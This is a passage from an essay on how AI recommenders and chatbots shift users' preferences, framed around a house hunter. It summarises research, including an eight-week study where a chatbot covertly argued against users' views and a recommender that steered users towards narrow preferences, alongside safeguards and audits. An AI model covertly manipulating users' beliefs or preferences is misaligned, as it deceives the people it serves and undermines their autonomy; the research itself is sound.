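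Other philosophers appeal to the preferences a person would have on reflection. Roderick Firth's ideal observer is fully informed, impartial and calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This standard could correct both the house hunter's romantic idea of gardens and the effect of a week of metro flats. But nobody can observe these idealised preferences, so someone has to guess them, and the guess depends on disputed views about rationality. For example, whether someone would endorse a nudge to pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140 depends on whether caring much less about the distant future counts as irrational. Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that a decision which changes who we are can be rational, because it also changes the basis for judging it.

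A system can also accept any change that came about without undue influence. The house hunter can then lose interest in gardens after helping a friend mow the lawn, but the system gets no credit if it caused that loss of interest by hiding homes with gardens. Deciding which influence is undue is difficult, because every selection of homes has some influence and some influence is welcome, as Diana's case shows. In a housing search the question is at least partly factual, because the system can record what it showed before each change and check whether it had left out the homes the user used to prefer.

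### If the shift fades

These positions conflict less if the preference returns to its earlier level. Suppose the garden pair's weight is 4 when the house hunter signs the contract and 10 again a month later. The metro flat's penalty is 4 points on the day of signing and 10 for most of the years afterwards, compared with 6 for the garden house. Even if 30% of the fall remains, as it did a week after the job choices, the weight is 8.2 and the garden house is still better. The initial preferences and those of the future resident both favour the garden house, and only the preferences at signing favour the flat.

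For preference shifts that fade, the system should therefore measure satisfaction well after the decision. If it asks a confirming question a few days later, it should show a balanced set of homes so that its selection doesn't renew the shift.

Some changes last longer than a housing search. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems argued for positions on British policy issues. Among people contacted again 5 to 10 months later, agreement had initially risen by 12.9 percentage points relative to a control conversation, and 1.9 points of that remained. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, shifts in moral judgment were still present after two weeks. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that after two weeks, a shift towards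 rule-based moral judgment had partly faded, while a shift towards judging actions by their consequences had not measurably weakened. These studies used chatbots that argued for a position, so their results may not apply to a system that only chooses which homes to show.

### Covert and open persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot could influence people without their noticing. The study's 3,160 participants used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

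The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. Rarity isn't the full explanation, though, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, and were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are probably also much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

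A housing system wouldn't have to wait for a chance to bring up homes, because every message is already about them. A smaller test in the same study may therefore be a closer comparison. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version told to present social media favourably shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This evidence is still indirect, because the chatbot was arguing for a position and the subject wasn't a personal purchase.

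The covert persuasion also had a small downside for the provider. People who used the persuasive chatbot rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased than people rated the ordinary one, and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could look for covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same prompts become more political. An auditor of a housing system could similarly compare the homes the system shows with all those that meet the user's hard constraints.

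### Safeguards and what they cost

Labels are an easy safeguard to add, but they may not reduce persuasion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Labelling policy messages as AI-generated or as written by a human expert did not change how persuasive they were, although most participants believed the labels.

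Slower and shorter messages did reduce persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly the speed and message length of expert debaters, so it sent about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of 294 words almost at once. This cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points, to about the level of debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. On 100-point scales, users' ratings of how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points, and their enjoyment by about 6. Limiting speed and length also does not restrict which options a system shows.

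Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a safeguard against that problem. They first trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a different recommender. They then trained new recommenders to maximise the sum of three scores, which measured how well each item matched the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. They call changes under random recommendations "natural" shifts.

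To check the method, they simulated users whose true preferences they knew. In the main test, the recommenders trained directly on these users. The table gives the total scores over a session:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
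| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| One step at a time, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead pushed users towards a narrow range of preferences. It scored highest when judged by users' final preferences, but slightly below zero when judged by their initial ones. The penalty corrected this but lowered the score on current preferences, which represents engagement, by 30%. The paper calls that reduction slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. When the researchers trained the recommenders on the learned model instead of the true users, the score on current preferences fell by only 14%, and the gain on initial preferences was about as large as before.

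Simply making the recommender short-sighted reduced engagement by 24% and protected users' initial preferences much less. It still shifted their preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

The researchers designed the simulation to reward shifting users' preferences, so these figures don't show how much real users would gain or how much engagement a real company would lose. The improved scores are also the ones that the penalty trained the recommender to improve. They show that training can keep a system close to a chosen standard, but not whether that standard is good.

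Random recommendations are a questionable standard for housing. If nine in ten affordable homes are flats near the metro, a random selection would be mostly such flats, and any resulting loss of interest in gardens would count as natural under the penalty.
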